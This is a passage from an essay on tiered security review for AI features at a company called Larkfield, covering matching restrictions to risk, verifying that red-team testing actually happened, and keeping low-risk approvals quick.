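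Jason Taylor, who is in charge of both technology and security at the software company Entrata, argues for a similar approach in TechRadar's *How to accelerate AI adoption without creating unnecessary security risk*. He recommends matching restrictions to the damage a failure could cause, so that staff can experiment freely with less sensitive data. This is one executive's opinion rather than a measured result, but he has to answer for both delays and breaches.

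Even with tiers, a review can still become a form-filling exercise. To check that testing took place, Larkfield's head of security picks one successful attack from the report on each high-tier feature and asks the tester to repeat it on the old version and then on the repaired one. This takes a few minutes, and a team that filled in the form without testing can't do it.

The low tier also has to be quick in practice. Larkfield promises a decision within one working day and publishes how long each decision took. If the average reaches a week, staff will have a good reason to bypass the gate, and the company should simplify it before blaming them.
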